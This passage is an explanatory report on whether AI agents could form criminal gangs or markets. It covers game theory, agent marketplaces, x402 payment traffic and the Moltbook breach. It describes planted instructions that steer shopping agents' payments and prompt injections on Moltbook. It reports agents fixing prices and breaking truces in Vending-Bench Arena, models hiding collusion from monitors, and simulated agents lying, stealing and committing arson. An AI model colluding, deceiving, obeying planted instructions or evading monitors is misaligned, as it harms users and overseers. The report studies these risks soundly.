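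Copies would still need computers to run on, and someone has to pay for those. Copies also tend to share weaknesses. If a piece of planted text can take over one copy, it can probably take over the others, and if investigators learn to recognise one, they may be able to recognise them all. An agent might therefore do as Reuter's heroin wholesalers did, who made sure that few of the people diluting the drug knew who they were working for.

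Agents that run the same model can have different goals, as when two customers each hire one to haggle with the other's agent. Such agents may be unusually good at predicting each other. Suppose they meet only once, with the payoffs above, and an agent that cooperates with a cheat gets 0. If an agent thinks there is a probability q that the other will make the same choice as it does, cooperating is worth 10q on average and cheating is worth 2q + 18(1 − q). Cooperating is therefore better if q is above 18/26, or about 0.69.

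Many game theorists reject this reasoning because one agent's choice does not cause the other's, and each agent does better by cheating whatever the other does. Other philosophers and theorists think an agent should treat its own choice as evidence about what its copy will do. Experiments are needed to find out how models actually behave. Copies may also choose differently because their instructions can differ and a model's output is partly random. The agents in the Hugging Face break-in, for instance, did not all make the same choice.

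Similar agents might also coordinate without exchanging messages. In a 2005 interview with Steelman (*Thomas Schelling*), Schelling described a road trip on which he and two friends separately worked out where they would meet if they lost each other in a city. All three chose the main post office, because they already expected to collect letters there. When he asked students where they would meet a stranger in New York, many in the 1950s chose the information desk at Grand Central Station, but later students almost never did. Shared experience made coordination possible, and copies of a model share nearly all of their training. A monitor that only reads messages could miss this kind of coordination.

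### Can a smart contract replace trust?

Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi studied criminal smart contracts in *The Ring of Gyges* (2016). They called a contract "commission-fair" if it guarantees that either the crime happens and the criminal gets paid, or neither happens. They argued that such contracts could work for leaking secrets and stealing cryptographic keys, and for some crimes in the physical world if they had a trustworthy source of news.

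A contract can also hold deposits. In the example above, an agent gains 8 by cheating in a single round. If each agent has to put down a deposit of 8 and loses it by cheating, the gain disappears, and even agents that will never meet again can cooperate. The agents with a d of 0.4 need a deposit of only about 2.7, because they already have some reason to care about the next round. A deposit discourages cheating, as shared secrets do in human gangs, and it works even on an agent that doesn't care about exposure, as long as it cares about money.

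A smart contract can enforce a deal only if it can detect cheating. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* explains that contracts get information from outside the blockchain through services called oracles. An oracle might confirm that a payment arrived or that a news site published a report. It would be harder to verify that a partner worked hard on a fraud, and no oracle can confirm that someone will keep quiet next year. Smart contracts are therefore better suited to buying a finished product than to running a long partnership. They make criminal markets easier, but they may make gangs less necessary, because an agent that can buy a service safely has less need for a permanent partner.

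Smart contracts could also help with the credit problem that Reuter described. A lender can see on the blockchain how much money a contract holds, without hiring an auditor who might inform on the borrower, but the police can see it too.

### Fake identities and hijacked partners

The threat of losing future business only deters cheating if a cheat can't come back under another name. On a blockchain, anyone can create as many addresses as they like. A cheat could rob one partner, open a new address and rob another, collecting 18 every round instead of once. No value of d makes cooperation more profitable than that. The cheat could also use several addresses to write itself good references.

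Agents could demand a deposit from newcomers or refuse to deal with anyone who has no history, but both rules would also keep out reliable newcomers. Developers have proposed registries on the Ethereum blockchain that would record agents' identities to support lawful trade between strangers. These registries could also help criminals keep track of who had cheated them, though a criminal agent would then have a public record for investigators to follow.

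An outsider can also take over a reliable agent by prompt injection, so that its partners can no longer rely on it. Human gangs have a similar problem with members who start working for the police, but getting a person to switch sides usually takes an arrest or months of undercover work, while one message might be enough for an agent.

Suppose a partner has a 60 per cent chance of surviving to the next round, and a survivor has a 20 per cent chance of being under someone else's control by then. The chance that it is still a useful partner is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48, which is just below the threshold of 0.5. An agent betrayed by a hijacked partner may also be unable to tell that the partner was hijacked. If it punishes every apparent betrayal, it will lose good partners, but if it forgives them all, real cheats can claim that they were hijacked. Police who wanted to break up a gang of agents might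 not need to take over many members, because the others could stop trusting one another.

### Copies, a market or a gang?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) divides failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents have the same goal but get in each other's way. Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion is undesirable cooperation between agents, such as two sellers agreeing to keep prices high.

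Miscoordination, conflict and collusion correspond roughly to the arrangements that criminal agents could choose. Copies with one goal might miscoordinate. For example, two might try to move the same stolen money, or one might set off an alarm that the others were avoiding. Agents that buy from each other risk conflict, since each would like to be paid without delivering. A gang is a form of collusion, and it has to overcome the conflicts between its members before it can harm anyone else.

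Hammond and colleagues also list seven things that make these failures more likely. Two are commitment problems, which the repeated game is about, and information asymmetries, which criminals try to overcome with signals. Multi-agent security covers attacks on the group, such as hijacking a partner. Network effects concern how changes spread through connected agents, and destabilising dynamics are feedback loops like the one in the flash crash. Selection pressures favour some behaviours over others when agents compete or learn. Emergent agency is the possibility that a group has goals or abilities that no member has alone.

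The last of these, like the emergent deviance Campedelli describes, is an objection to explaining gangs by what each member stands to gain. A harmful group might form without any of its members working out that they would gain from cooperating. But once members can keep stolen money for themselves, the group will last only if something stops them from cheating.

If a crime mainly needs skill and computing power, theory predicts that an agent will work alone or with copies of itself. That should be the usual case for crimes committed entirely on computers. If the agent needs something it can't copy, such as a stolen password or a person who can open a bank account, theory predicts that it will buy it on a market, provided it can check what it is buying. Campedelli mentions a 2015 case in which an AI agent bought illegal goods online without needing to join a gang.

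A gang makes sense only when its members have separate interests and need each other repeatedly, for work that is hard to check under a contract. They also have to last long enough, and be recognisable enough, for the threat of lost business to matter. In a fraud, for example, one agent might have access to a company's accounts for months while another handles the victims, with each depending on the other to stay quiet. Most current agents would find this difficult because they keep little memory between jobs and can't easily prove who they are. Developers are working on both problems, since lawful customers also want agents that remember them and that they can trust.

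## Do AI agents already trade with one another?

AI agents trade with one another, but the trade that researchers can document is small, and people own both the markets and the money. The best-documented case is a market in an Anthropic office, where agents exchanged about $4,000 worth of employees' belongings in a week. One online payment system carried more than 136 million payments in nine months, but most of them moved between linked wallets, and some wallets paid themselves. The total is therefore not the proof of an agent economy that some people took it to be.

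### What agents might sell each other

*Virtual Agent Economies* gives an example of how agents could make everyday trades. Two people each ask an assistant to book a holiday, and both assistants want the same accommodation on the same date. One assistant pays the other to give way, and the other can later spend that money on a request that matters more to its user. People rarely make such deals, because finding the other guest and haggling would take longer than choosing another hotel.

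Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents could use their own currency. Limits on exchanging it for dollars would slow the spread of a crash from the agents' market to everyone else's. But no one company or government can decide how separate the two markets are. If one company restricts its agents to a special currency, its competitors can let theirs pay in dollars. An open agent economy that nobody planned would in practice consist of agents taking part in the human economy, and it would be hard to measure because their purchases would be mixed with everyone else's.

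They also expect people with more capable agents to get better deals, and to get them repeatedly because agents can negotiate quickly.

### A simulated market

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned and sealed market built at Microsoft. Some agents represented customers and others represented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. A customer might want flautas at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. Its agent could search for restaurants, ask their agents questions and pay. The restaurants' agents could answer and propose an order. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. The researchers invented the customers, the businesses and the money.

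They scored each purchase as

U = V × F − P

V is what the customer would pay to have the whole request met, which the researchers set at twice the usual price of the items. F is 1 if the purchase meets every part of the request and 0 otherwise. P is the price. If the meal usually costs $12, V is $24. An agent that pays $11 at a restaurant that meets the whole request scores 13, while one that pays $11 at a restaurant without live music scores −11.

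GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible score when the software gave them the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, though the leading companies' models still did better than a rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. When the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, the customers' total score fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents wrote to only a few businesses, however many they could see.

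The agents were also poor at comparing offers. They accepted the first proposal they received between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. A business in such a market gains more from answering quickly than from lowering its prices. The agents' preference for first offers would also help swindlers, who can answer first because they have no real product to prepare.

Bansal and colleagues then let some businesses cheat by claiming false awards, making up reviews, spreading scares about food poisoning at competitors, or planting instructions telling customers' agents to choose them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two small open models often sent every payment to the business that had planted the instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell in between. Against the strongest planted instructions in the restaurant market, it sent an average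 of 1.6 out of 3 payments to the cheating business.

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results probably overstate how easily current agents can be fooled. The market also had no memory, so a cheated customer could not warn anyone or avoid the same restaurant next time. The experiment did not test whether the restaurants' agents would fix prices together, as agents have done in some other experiments.

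### Real goods in an office

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market for real goods in which 69 employees in San Francisco let the company's Claude models trade for them in December 2025. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what price. Each agent got $100 to spend. The agents then posted offers in the company's chat system, haggled and closed deals without asking their owners again.

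The agents made 186 deals, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods, which ranged from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. One man's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. Another agent, while negotiating for its user to spend a day with a colleague's dog, said it had just moved into a new place. Nobody had programmed a bargaining procedure, so the agents had to find partners, make counteroffers and agree on prices in ordinary language.

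Anthropic ran the market four times at once, but only the deals from one run counted. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model, or by the much smaller Haiku 4.5. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

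Tomašev and colleagues expected this, but the people on the losing side did not notice. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference to its results. If owners can't tell a good bargain from a bad one, they would probably also miss a dishonest agent that kept a dollar from each sale, although Anthropic reports no such case.

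The participants were volunteers from one company, dealing with colleagues they would see again, and every agent was a version of Claude. Agents representing strangers would have more reason to lie. Even so, this market met the definition of an agent economy while it lasted, because agents acted on both sides of repeated exchanges and set the prices.

### How agents pay online

Agents that buy from strangers need a payment system that works for very small sums, and card fees are too high for that. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) gives the usual charge for an online card payment through Stripe in the United States as 2.9 per cent plus 30 cents. If an agent bought a weather report for one cent, the fee would be about thirty times the price.

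Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, released an alternative called x402 in May 2025. It is named after "402 Payment Required", an internet error code that had hardly ever been used. *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (2026) describes how a purchase works. An agent asks a website for data. The site replies with a price, such as one cent, and the agent signs an authorisation for that amount in a stablecoin. A company known as a facilitator submits the payment to the blockchain, and the site delivers the data. The facilitator normally also pays the blockchain's fee, so the buyer pays only the price of the data.

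According to *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026), x402 has far more traffic than its competitors, which include Stripe and Tempo Labs' Machine Payments Protocol, Google's Agent Payments Protocol, and Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. A public dashboard attributed about 130 million payments to x402 by May 2026. Its monthly traffic peaked in late 2025 and has since fallen.

### How much of the traffic is real

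Anyone can read these payments on the blockchain, but it is much harder to tell what they were for. An x402 payment looks the same there as any other stablecoin transfer that uses the same kind of authorisation, so *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) treats the number of such transfers as an upper limit on x402 payments.

*How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 280 days of records, up to 23 June 2026, from Base, one of the two blockchains that carry most x402 traffic. Counting only transfers sent by 30 known facilitators reduced the number of payments only slightly, from 140 million to 137 million, but reduced their total value from $772 million to $44 million. The remaining payments averaged about 32 cents.

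The researchers then traced where each wallet's money came from and where it went next. A wallet that pays itself hasn't bought anything. Nor has a group of wallets that only pass the same money around. They sorted the payments into three groups:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% | $23.9 million |
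| To another wallet in a linked group that is not completely closed | 63.8% | 16.8% | $7.4 million |
| To a wallet with no known link to the payer | 15.0% | 29.1% | $12.8 million |

One operator in the middle group put $40 or $50 into each of 337 wallets. These wallets made about 31.6 million payments to a single collecting wallet, which returned 98 per cent of what it received to the address that had funded the scheme. Three wallets in the first group paid themselves about 27 million times in November 2025, then all stopped within the same two seconds.

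Operators had a reason to do this, and it cost them almost nothing. Public rankings order services by number of completed payments, and promoters of several crypto tokens point to high traffic. Facilitators paid the blockchain fees for all 137 million payments, which Ling and colleagues estimate at about $356,000 in total. On 1 January 2026 the largest facilitator began charging for each payment, and traffic collapsed. Some of the biggest operators shut down around the same time, so the charge may not explain the whole fall.

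Payments within a linked group can be genuine. For example, a company that manages wallets for thousands of customers might fund them all from one account and use x402 to record real sales in its internal books. Ling and colleagues therefore put genuine trade over the 280 days at between $187,861 and $20.3 million, or about $670 to $72,000 a day. The lower figure covers only payments from apparently unconnected payers to services listed in the main public catalogue. The upper figure includes everything they could not prove to be circular.

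The upper figure is probably far too high. A statistical model trained on human judgements classed 88 per cent of the payers with no known links as behaving like manufactured traffic. The researchers trust this result only to a limited extent, because a real agent that buys data every minute behaves much like a program that is faking purchases. But the catalogue also suggests that the figure is too high, since its 25,163 listings on Base led to only 811 different recipients, of which 249 had ever earned $10. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) also found money circulating in x402 traffic. In one day's records, addresses that passed on at least 95 per cent of what they received accounted for 42 per cent of the value, and the paper calls the system's economic throughput "negligible".

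None of these figures measures trade between agents. The records don't show whether an AI agent or an ordinary script made a payment, and many sellers are probably conventional data services that charge for access, so most real x402 purchases probably have an agent on one side at most. Much of the real demand also seems to come from people. The payers of catalogue services were more active at some hours than others, as people are, while the wallets that moved money in circles were almost equally active day and night.

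### Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network that led to Yampolskiy's prediction, appeared on 28 January 2026. It resembles Reddit, with topic forums, comments and votes. Its founder, Matt Schlicht, said he left all the coding to AI. Within days it had a claimed 1.5 million registered agents.

The security company Wiz soon found that the figure of 1.5 million agents meant little. Its *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers browsed the site like ordinary visitors and, within minutes, found a key in its public code that gave access to the whole database. The records listed about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Anyone could register millions of agents with a simple program. People could also post as agents, because the site had no way to check whether a poster was an AI.

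The database held 35,000 email addresses and the login keys of every agent, so an intruder could have taken over any account on the site. Strangers could also rewrite posts that thousands of agents would read. Wiz told the site's operators on the evening of 31 January, and they closed the last gap just over three hours later. Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same fault independently.

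Wiz found access keys for OpenAI's models in some of 4,060 private conversations between agents. These keys are worth money because anyone who has one can use the models at the owner's expense. Wiz describes the agents as sharing the keys and mentions no payment.

Only a small share of the registered agents seems to have been active. Michael Riegler and Sushant Gautam of the Norwegian research institute Simula collected 19,802 posts and 2,812 comments from the first three days for their *Risk Assessment Report Moltbook Platform & Moltbot Ecosystem* (2026). These came from 8,827 agents, fewer than 1% of those registered.

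Riegler and Gautam counted 506 prompt injections, or planted instructions, in this material. These are a bigger problem on a site like Moltbook than on an ordinary web page, because each agent's posts become input for the others. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* warns that one planted instruction could spread through the whole network as agents repeat it. However, the count covers attempts, which work only if another agent obeys. The *Magentic Marketplace* results suggest that whether an agent obeys would depend heavily on the model behind it.

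People caused much of the manipulation. The most active manipulators included accounts with names like "TheHackerMan", and Riegler explains in Simula's *New security risks emerge when AI agents interact at scale* that their owners had told them to behave that way. He described the site as very messy and said it looked like a sophisticated crypto scam.

Nearly 20 per cent of the posts that the Simula researchers analysed concerned cryptocurrency or automated finance. If that share holds for the three-day sample, almost 4,000 posts were on these subjects, though they were not necessarily scams. Some agents launched and promoted coins in a way that resembled a well-known fraud in which promoters talk up a price and then sell. In Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, a researcher who joined the site disguised as a bot reported finding mostly spam and scams instead of the deep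 conversations between machines he had hoped for.

### Did the agents influence one another?

For a crowd to become a market, traders have to remember who delivered and who didn't, and others have to act on that information. Researchers who studied Moltbook over the following weeks disagree about whether anything like this developed.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) examined the site when it had more than two million registered agents. It found no stable ranking of influential agents, no consensus and no shared memory. Without these, an agent that cheated could expect to soon find other partners who would trust it.

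*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and was more positive. Its agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular forums and enforced them on others. Both findings can be true, because an agent can imitate the posts that get votes regardless of who wrote them, while trade based on trust depends on a particular partner's record.

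Moltbook votes were also poor evidence of an agent's reputation. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of posts collected 96.64 per cent of all upvotes. One person could register many agents, so a popular post might have won other agents' approval or been upvoted by its author's own bots. Agents that chose business partners by their Moltbook scores would therefore have been easy to cheat.

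### Skills and Molt Road

Many Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, whose users exchange add-ons known as skills on a site called ClawHub. A skill is a folder of instructions and programs that teaches an agent a new task. Fortune reported that 14 fake skills posing as cryptocurrency trading tools appeared on the site within days. They infected users' computers, and one reached the site's front page. This was theft from people who owned agents, presumably by other people.

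On 1 February 2026, Hudson Rock, a company that tracks stolen passwords, announced in *The Autonomous Adversary* that it had discovered Molt Road, "a black market for autonomous agents", where agents were supposedly trading stolen logins, malicious skills and unpublished software flaws. The company predicted that agents would buy logins there, hold companies to ransom and spend the money on more computing power.

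If true, this would be the criminal market that economic theory predicts, in which agents buy the access they can't get by copying themselves. But Hudson Rock supports the claim with a screenshot of listings and doesn't document a completed sale. A listing costs nothing to post, and the seller may have no stolen login to deliver. Hudson Rock's account of how an agent would build a criminal business is a hypothetical that begins with "Imagine". Hudson Rock also accepted Moltbook's figure of nearly 900,000 active agents and presented its growth from zero in 72 hours as a sign of danger, although a single person could have registered most of them.

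According to Vectra AI's *Molt Road and the Automation of Underground Marketplaces*, agents register on the site through a programming interface, offer services, complete paid tasks and build a reputation, while people can only watch. Its creator openly modelled it on Silk Road, the online drug market that the FBI closed in 2013. Vectra AI describes transactions as automated, but this is an account of how the site is supposed to work and does not establish that anyone bought anything. Both companies sell protection against the kind of attack they warn about.

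Better evidence would be a payment from one agent's wallet to another's, followed by the delivery of a working login. Even then, the seller might be a human thief using a bot to make the sale. Molt Road shows that a person was willing to build an illegal market for agents within days of Moltbook's launch, but it doesn't show how many agents would use one.

### Who owned the money, and who gained?

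The office market was an agent economy, but Yampolskiy claimed that agents would "start" one. Whether this market is an example of that depends partly on whose money the agents traded with and whose purposes they served.

In San Francisco, the agents did neither. Anthropic supplied the $100 budgets and paid each employee in gift cards, adjusted for what their agent had bought and sold. The closest an agent came to buying something for itself was when an employee, Mikaela, told hers to buy itself a present for under $5, and it chose 19 ping-pong balls for $3. Anthropic keeps them in the office on Claude's behalf, but Mikaela ordered the purchase and it came out of her budget.

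The blockchain doesn't show who controls the wallets that use x402, but the pattern of payments suggests that their operators have a business motive. These operators rose in the rankings, and facilitators bore the cost. On Moltbook, the clearest gains also went to people. Axios' *No humans needed* (2026) reported that a crypto token named MOLT, launched alongside the site, rose by more than 1,800 per cent in a day, helped by the news that the investor Marc Andreessen had followed Moltbook's account. People who held the token throughout that rise made large gains, at least on paper. In March 2026 Meta acquired Moltbook, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

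In any economy, most of those who earn money also spend it. If agents ran their own economy, some wallets that sold services would spend the income on services from other wallets, and the payments would form a web. Ling and colleagues looked for such a web and found almost no sign of one. Payments on Base ran one way, from many payers to a few collecting wallets, and the sellers had few customers in common.

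Ordinary shops and their customers would produce a similar pattern, so it doesn't prove that the payments were fake. But it makes a hidden economy of self-supporting agents unlikely on the most heavily used system built for them. A few such agents could still be among the unlinked payers, where an agent spending its own earnings would look the same as one spending its owner's money.

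## Do agents collude or commit crimes together in experiments?

AI agents readily fix prices in experiments, as much simpler pricing programs did before them. None of the best-known experiments has produced a criminal gang. The sellers that learned to punish cheating had no clearly illegal aim, while the agents that set out to break rules mostly failed to enforce deals with one another.

### Programs that learned to punish

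Companies that fix prices agree to charge more than they could if they competed. Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple learning programs can get the same result without an agreement. They simulated a market in which two sellers with equal costs set their prices at the same moment, round after round. Each seller was a program with a table of scores, one for every price it could charge after every pair of prices in the previous round. After each round, the program updated the score Q of the price it had just used:

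new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × best score available next round)

Here α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight it gives to later profits. The programs usually chose the price with the highest score but sometimes tried another at random. They could not send messages and were given no information about cartels.

The researchers measured collusion as the share of a cartel's extra profit that the sellers managed to get:

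Δ = (π − πN) / (πM − πN)

π is the sellers' average profit, πN is what they would earn by competing, and πM is what they would earn by pricing like a monopolist. Δ is therefore 0 under competition and 1 in a perfect cartel. In the main experiment each unit cost 1 to make. Competing sellers would have charged about 1.47 and a monopolist about 1.92. The programs reached a Δ of about 0.85. With three sellers it fell to 0.64, and with four to 0.56.

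High prices could mean that the programs had failed to learn how to compete. To check, the researchers forced one program to undercut the other for a single round. The other responded by cutting its own price, and over the next several rounds both prices rose back to their earlier levels. The program that undercut usually lost more profit than it gained. Lasting cooperation requires this kind of punishment in theory, and the programs learned it by trial and error. But that took hundreds of thousands of rounds, which would be centuries in a shop that changes its prices once a day.

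Language models don't need that long. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had GPT-4 agents run the sellers in a similar market for 300 rounds. In each round, an agent saw earlier prices, its own profits and the notes it had written to itself. The prompt was to maximise the user's long-run profit, with no mention of collusion, and the agents again could not talk to each other.

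Prices still settled above the competitive level, and how far above depended on the wording of the prompt. Agents told to avoid actions that would undermine profitability set higher prices than agents reminded that lower prices usually sell more. The agents' notes suggested that fear of a price war was one reason. Neither prompt reads like an invitation to collude, so a shopkeeper could cause these higher prices without meaning to.

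These sellers stay together and punish cheating, so they meet two of the conditions for a gang, persistence and enforcement. But they don't divide any work, and their aim may not be illegal, because competition law generally forbids agreements to raise prices and applies much less to sellers who learn without an agreement not to undercut each other.

### Shops that formed cartels and broke them

Agents that can talk to each other do make agreements. The best-known examples come from Vending-Bench Arena, a competition run by Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by putting them in charge of small businesses. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes the single-player version, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it. Each agent starts with $500 and instructions to do whatever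 it takes to have as much money as possible at the end of the year.

In the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in a July 2026 match could email each other, trade and send money. They knew their rivals were AIs, but not which model ran which machine, because the models used human pseudonyms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had about $7,000, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had about $3,200.

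Sol and two other AI agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle. According to TechCrunch's account of the match, quoted in Reece (2026), Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15 and promised that they would all sell out at a profit within days. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14 for a chance to take their customers.

TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also identified price coordination as an antitrust problem but went ahead with it. Its record balance of $11,182 isn't evidence that cartels are profitable, because it came from the single-player version of the test, where Opus 5 had no rivals to collude with.

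Earlier models behaved similarly. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel in the Arena and that the price of bottled water rose to $3. We can't calculate Δ for these matches without knowing what the same agents would have charged if they had competed.

The tendency to collude has not declined steadily as models have improved. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this model joined cartels less often than its predecessors, but seemed to hold back because it feared the consequences, not because it thought price-fixing was wrong. A model like that might well collude if it thought nobody was watching. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that the later model Fable 5 was the only one to propose fixing prices in a match against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. Twelve runs are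 enough to show that this was common, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43 to 95 per cent.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to a real business. People bluff in board games without being dishonest in general, and an instruction to do whatever it takes sounds like the rules of a game. But a real owner might well give an agent the same instruction, and the agent's own standards would then be the main thing keeping it honest. I find the second argument more persuasive for Opus 5, because the model had identified the legal problem before it acted.

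The Arena agents are more like a gang than the silent pricing programs are, because a cartel based on an explicit agreement would be illegal in a real market. They also face the same rivals for a simulated year. But each agent runs its own shop, so they don't divide up work, and the broken truces show that their agreements bound them only weakly. This may be partly because the agents know the end date, so a threat to stop cooperating matters less as the year runs out.

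Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a wholesale customer that depended on it for stock, so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. It could then have punished the competitor for cutting prices by withholding stock, which is a much stronger threat than an angry email. The plan resembles the Miami syndicate's control of bookmakers' racing news.

### Collusion that a monitor might miss

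Sol proposed its price floor in plain language, so anyone reading the agents' email could have caught it. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani et al., 2024) studied coordination that is harder to detect because agents hide it inside messages that look innocent. The paper defined the problem formally and tested whether language models had the skills needed to do this. Most models of the time had little ability, but GPT-4 did markedly better.

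Those results are now two years old and are weak evidence about the limits of current models. The researchers also gave the models tasks that called for hidden communication, so the results measure ability and don't show whether a model would choose to hide anything when left to itself.

*Colosseum* (2026) instead looks for the damage that collusion does. Its agents are supposed to work together on one goal and can talk on a message board. They collude if some of them pursue a different goal of their own. The method uses all the agents' choices to calculate what would have happened if a subset of them had chosen differently, without rerunning the whole conversation.

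For example, suppose five agents plan a company's deliveries and could save it $100 a day, but two of them trade easy routes with each other and the company saves only $70. If changing those two agents' choices alone would restore the full $100, the missing $30 is due to them. An honest mistake could cause the same loss, so an auditor also needs to read what the agents wrote. *Colosseum* examines both messages and actions because agents might discuss a scheme and never carry it out, or carry one out without discussing it, as copies of one model might.

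Being able to hide messages would help a gang survive, but it doesn't meet any of the four conditions. We have to look to less controlled experiments for evidence of agents choosing to break rules over a longer period.

### Emergence World

Emergence AI, a company that develops agent software, built a simulated town called Emergence World. In a May 2026 paper, *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues describe running five copies of the town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents in one town all used Claude Sonnet 4.6, those in another Gemini 3 Flash, those in a third Grok 4.1 Fast and those in a fourth GPT-5-mini. The agents in the fifth used a mix of all four models.

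Agents had jobs, long-term memories and more than 120 tools. They could write blogs, visit the library, pay each other and vote on new laws. Each agent's energy fell constantly, and an agent died if its energy ran out. Recharging cost credits, which agents could steal or earn, mainly by persuading the others that their work deserved a grant.

Only successful punches, thefts and arsons counted as crimes. The researchers checked lies separately against records such as the agents' credit balances. The crime totals below come from Emergence AI's own web page, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, and the counts of confirmed lies come from the paper.

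| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 12 |

Grok's agents committed crimes at about the same rate as Gemini's, roughly four or five per agent per day, but their total was much lower because they were all dead after about four days. GPT-5-mini's agents committed few crimes mainly because they did little at all, even to survive.

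Claude's town had no crime, but it had the most confirmed lies, with 18. Agents told their neighbours that they had run out of credits and were about to shut down, when records showed that they still had some. The count excludes 11 statements in which agents spread false claims as part of experiments they had announced. In one of these, Anvil told another agent, Spark, to publish the false claim. Although they had declared what they were doing, two agents dividing the work of a deception is closer to organised wrongdoing than most of the 683 crimes in Gemini's town.

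### Did bad company corrupt Claude?

Claude's agents did commit crimes in the mixed town. Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can learn unsafe norms from its peers and argues that safety is a property of the group of agents, not of a single model.

The evidence for this is one episode. Flora, a Gemini agent, burned the library twice and also twice burned down the home of Kade, a Claude agent. On the tenth day, Kade threatened Flora and then stole from it twice. Akkil and colleagues count the threat and the thefts as three violations, although a threat is not a crime under their definition. Kade committed no other violations in more than 4,000 actions, and the other Claude agent committed no crimes.

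Kade may have picked up its neighbours' habits, or it may have been retaliating for the burning of its house, which had not happened in the all-Claude town. Less retaliation might also explain why Grok's agents became more peaceful in the mixed town, where violations fell from 4.6 to 0.4 per cent of their actions. In Grok's own town, one punch led to another within minutes, and an agent with fewer violent neighbours has less to retaliate against. Akkil and colleagues credit the restraining influence of the other agents, which is also possible.

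The researchers also conclude that crime depended on the model and not on the agent's role. Yet the three Gemini agents in the mixed town behaved very differently. Flora and Mira were responsible for 216 of the 237 violations the researchers counted there, while Anchor had only three, even though its role was to create conflict, if necessary through physical confrontation. The model clearly mattered, but something else must have too.

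The paper's count of 237 violations also doesn't match the 352 crimes on the company's web page, so it would be unwise to rely on the exact numbers. According to the page, the count levelled off when seven of the ten agents died. That is a simpler explanation than self-restraint, a possibility raised in the paper.

### Were there any gangs in the town?

The 683 crimes in Gemini's town don't show whether agents worked together, because the total counts acts by individual agents. Gang warfare could produce that total, but so could ten agents who each punch someone a few times a day and never cooperate. Some journalists still thought the agents had colluded. Riethmüller wrote in *Research simulation* that the total made one suspect "mafia-like structures".

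The agents' attempts to make corrupt deals are better evidence. In Grok's town, agents offered to buy votes about 25 times and offered bribes five times. Akkil and colleagues checked such offers in every town against the records of votes and payments, and found only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. In the other cases, the money never arrived, the recipient sent it back, or the target voted the other way. In one of the two completed trades, the agent that received the payment later refunded it and publicly rejected the deal. In the other, two agents voted for each other's proposals without exchanging money.

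The agents had plenty of time and memory and were willing to break rules, but they seldom managed to complete a corrupt bargain, let alone build a lasting group around one. This fits the theory that enforcement is the main obstacle. It could also mean that these models, mostly the cheaper versions of their families, were bad at following through on anything complicated.

### Crime on the menu

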